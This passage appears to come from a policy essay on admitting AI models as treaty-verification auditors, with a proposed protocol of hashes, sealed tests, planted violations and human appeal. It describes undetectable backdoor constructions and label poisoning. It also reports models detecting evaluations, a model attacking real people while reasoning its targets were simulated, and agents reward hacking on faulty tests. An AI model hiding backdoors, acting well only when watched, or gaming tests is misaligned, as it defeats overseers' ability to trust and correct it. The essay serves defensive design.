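A matching hash shows that the agreed model is running, but not that it was free of backdoors when the parties agreed on it. Brotz's rule against additional functions requires somebody to compare the device with a design, but a model's weights are billions of numbers set by a training program rather than specified in a design.

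The parties could retrain the model from agreed code and data and check that this produces the same weights. A match would show how the model was made, but not that it has only the intended functions.

### Backdoors that tests can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In one construction, the attacker adds a check to a finished model so that it gives whatever answer the attacker wants when the input carries a valid digital signature. Only someone with the attacker's secret key can make such an input. A tester could eventually try all million sequences on the box with four buttons, but has no realistic chance of guessing a signature. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signature and that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who could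 read the program might find the check.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof that this backdoor is undetectable covers one family of methods, those that learn from randomly generated features of the data, and doesn't extend to large language models. The host and inspector could prevent this tampering by generating the random numbers jointly, as they can for the random fields in network traffic, and re-running the training to check that the builder used them.

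Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a partial reply. Suppose an attacker can plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, for instance by marking records that contain a trigger as "compliant". The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker can't use it to plant a backdoor either.

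Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew, but with a cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

This result is of limited use to a treaty inspector because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an inspector is unlikely to have before the first attack. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes directly into the weights, tampers with the random numbers or tailors the training inputs to a secret key. A host that supplies a finished model could do any of these.

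The inspector should therefore rely only on a model that it or an ally built. The host then faces the risk of leaks and false accusations, but it can limit both without searching the weights for backdoors. It can limit leaks by examining the output filter completely, and false accusations by appealing against verdicts. The inspector needn't show the host the weights, because a hash commits it to one version. Keeping them secret also makes it harder for the host to prepare misleading inputs, which Shumailov and colleagues warn attackers can do with an open model.

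This arrangement breaks the principle that neither party may bring a black box. Even the builder of a large model doesn't fully understand it, so negotiators would have to write an explicit exception. The exception is easier to defend if the model can communicate only through the filter.

### When a model recognises a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. In one alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

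The figure doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. If it also suspected a test in 96% of real jobs, its suspicion wouldn't help distinguish the two. The figure also doesn't show that the model behaved differently when it suspected a test. And the model was a general-purpose agent, not a tool for sorting records.

An acceptance test could mislead if an auditing model reports violations correctly when it detects a test and hides them otherwise. If the model detects a test 96% of the time during testing and never mistakes real use for a test, it will miss about 4% of violations during testing and all of them in real use. It would therefore pass a test that allows it to miss up to 5% of violations.

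The key question is whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes the result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators with access to the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

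Other evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can make its behaviour look better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which covert misbehaviour increased after researchers removed the parts of a model's reasoning that mentioned a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage about Apollo Research, an outside tester that examined two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo Research didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

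A model's failure in a test should count against it even if its reasoning describes the setting as simulated. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in replications the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault despite that reasoning. An auditing model could similarly pass a real violation because it mistook the record for part of an exercise.

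The parties can measure how well their test cases resemble real ones. They could give the model 1,000 records, half of them real and half invented, and ask it which are which. Guessing would get about 500 right, and a score above about 530 would suggest that the model can tell them apart. The model might be rigged to do badly on this test, so the parties should also train a separate program to find differences between the real and invented records.

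*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models could tell tests from real deployment. AISI has also built a tool that makes test settings look more like real ones.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps less than it used to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's report, that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than expected. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals, partly because awareness of a test may never appear in the model's reasoning. An inspector that built its own model has that access.

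### Why a new version needs a new approval

A newer model may be better at most tasks but no better at the one for which the parties approved its predecessor. Suppose the parties test a model on 92 pairs of records, and in each pair it has to pick the record that breaks the rules. It picks correctly in 55 pairs, or 60%, which just meets their pass mark. Two later versions score about 50%, and a third version scores lower.

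These results wouldn't prove that the later versions are worse. The approved model may have been a little lucky, since someone tossing a coin would get at least 55 pairs right about 4% of the time.

But the party that wants to use a new version has to show that it works. If the agreement accepted later versions automatically, it would admit tools without evidence that they can do the task. *rTaste* (2026) gives a related reason for caution. Its research agents proposed experiments based on new papers, and larger models made more useful proposals, but the agents were not as good at judging their own proposals.

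Changing an AI model's instructions can also change its behavior, even when its weights stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming tasks in which one of the tests was faulty. The rules forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. When the instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents (44%) cheated.

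The approved version should therefore include the instructions, software, settings and output filter as well as the weights, and one hash can cover them all. Changing any of them should require a new test. Retesting a model takes much less work than retesting a detector, because a model can read thousands of records in a day and the test cases can be reused as long as they stay secret.

*TRUCE* (2024) describes ways to run a private test on a private model without either owner seeing the other's material. One uses trusted execution environments, and another uses a neutral third party. The second would suit a treaty better if both sides can find a third party they trust.

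### A protocol for admitting a model

These problems suggest a procedure that doesn't depend on understanding the weights:

1. The host, the inspector and, if possible, a neutral state each build a model. Each deposits a hash of its complete version and then changes nothing.
2. Host and inspector each deposit sealed test cases with the correct answers.
3. Each model reads all the cases separately and has to meet agreed limits for false alarms and misses.
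4. In real use, each model reads the same sampled records, with planted violations among them, and can't see the other models' answers.
5. If all the models find a record compliant, the inspector learns only that it passed. If any model flags it, the host can appeal to people.

The sealed cases should reflect what each party fears. The host would contribute permitted work that looks suspicious, such as a security company testing its own network, and the inspector would contribute violations that look innocent. Either party could abuse this by writing cases that no model could solve, so they need to agree on a format. After the test, they would open the cases that at least one model got wrong and discard any whose right answer they can't agree on. They should agree in advance on a limit to how many cases can be discarded.

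The planted violations are the best protection against a model that behaves well only in tests. They have to look like the host's real records, which the inspector has never seen, so the inspector could write instructions for altering a real record, for example by replacing an approved training dataset with a banned one. A simple program inside the facility would apply the instructions to a randomly chosen record and later compare the models' answers with the known result. If a model catches 59 planted violations in a row, the parties can be 95% confident that its miss rate for violations of that kind is below 5%.

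Keeping the models apart is an easy precaution, because a simple circuit can compare their final answers. A model that could see which of the others' answers had been accepted might copy a shortcut, such as passing long records without analysing them. Vaid's experiments, in which agents wrote code rather than audited anyone, make this plausible but don't prove it. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase over agents working alone to one sentence about what gets accepted. If one sentence can have that effect, examples of accepted answers might too.

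Separate models also limit the damage from a backdoor. Suppose the host has rigged its own model to pass everything, and the other two models each miss 10% of violations. A violation then goes undetected only if both miss it, which would happen 1% of the time if their errors were independent. Their errors are probably correlated, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. The parties should count how often both models miss the same planted violation instead of multiplying the two rates.

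The drawback is more false alarms. If each of the three models flags one honest job in 1,000, a round of 3,000 checks will produce about nine appeals.

An appeal could start with fresh copies of the models reading the record again. If any of them still flags it, the host can provide more evidence inside the guarded computers, such as the customer's contract. After that, one person from each side reads only the disputed passage. If they disagree, a neutral person decides.

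Those people will remember what they read, which is the problem the model was supposed to prevent. The host should therefore be allowed to refuse human review up to a few times a year, and the parties would record each refusal as an unresolved case.

Automatic penalties would be unwise even if error rates were low. Cankaya notes that Anthropic deliberately did not connect the output of Clio, its tool for analysing how customers use Claude, to automatic enforcement. Rival states have more reason than Anthropic to keep people involved in enforcement decisions.

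### Tasks that are narrow enough today

A verification task is narrow enough for an AI model if both parties can agree on the right answers to a large set of cases before they see the model's answers. They should also have another way to check any answer they dispute.

| Task | Can the parties agree on the right answers? | Sensible role for a model today |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a running model is on an approved list | Yes | None, because comparing hashes is enough |
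| Tell training from ordinary use by power and memory readings | Yes, by running known jobs | Screening, with a re-run to confirm |
| Check code against a specific description | Mostly | Screening, with human appeal |
| Find banned uses in requests and answers | In clear cases | Choosing records for people to review |
| Decide whether a new model is safe enough to approve | No | None as a decision-maker |

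Where a question has an exact answer, an ordinary program is usually better than a model. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. It was right only 35% of the time, but it wrote a correct checking program more often than that. Current models are much stronger, but a short program still has the advantage that both parties can read it.

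Telling training from ordinary use is probably the best task for a first trial. The parties can run thousands of known jobs on test machines, so nobody can dispute the right answers, and they can re-run sampled jobs as an independent check. The trial should include jobs that a hostile team has disguised, for example by adding useless calculations to make training look like ordinary use.

Banned uses are harder because the parties may disagree about what the ban covers. Negotiators can make the task easier by replacing a broad question, such as whether 500 posts are covert propaganda, with specific ones, such as whether the customer requested invented identities, whether the posts claim to come from citizens of the target country, and whether they hide who paid for them. The parties can write test cases for each question and leave the final judgement to people.
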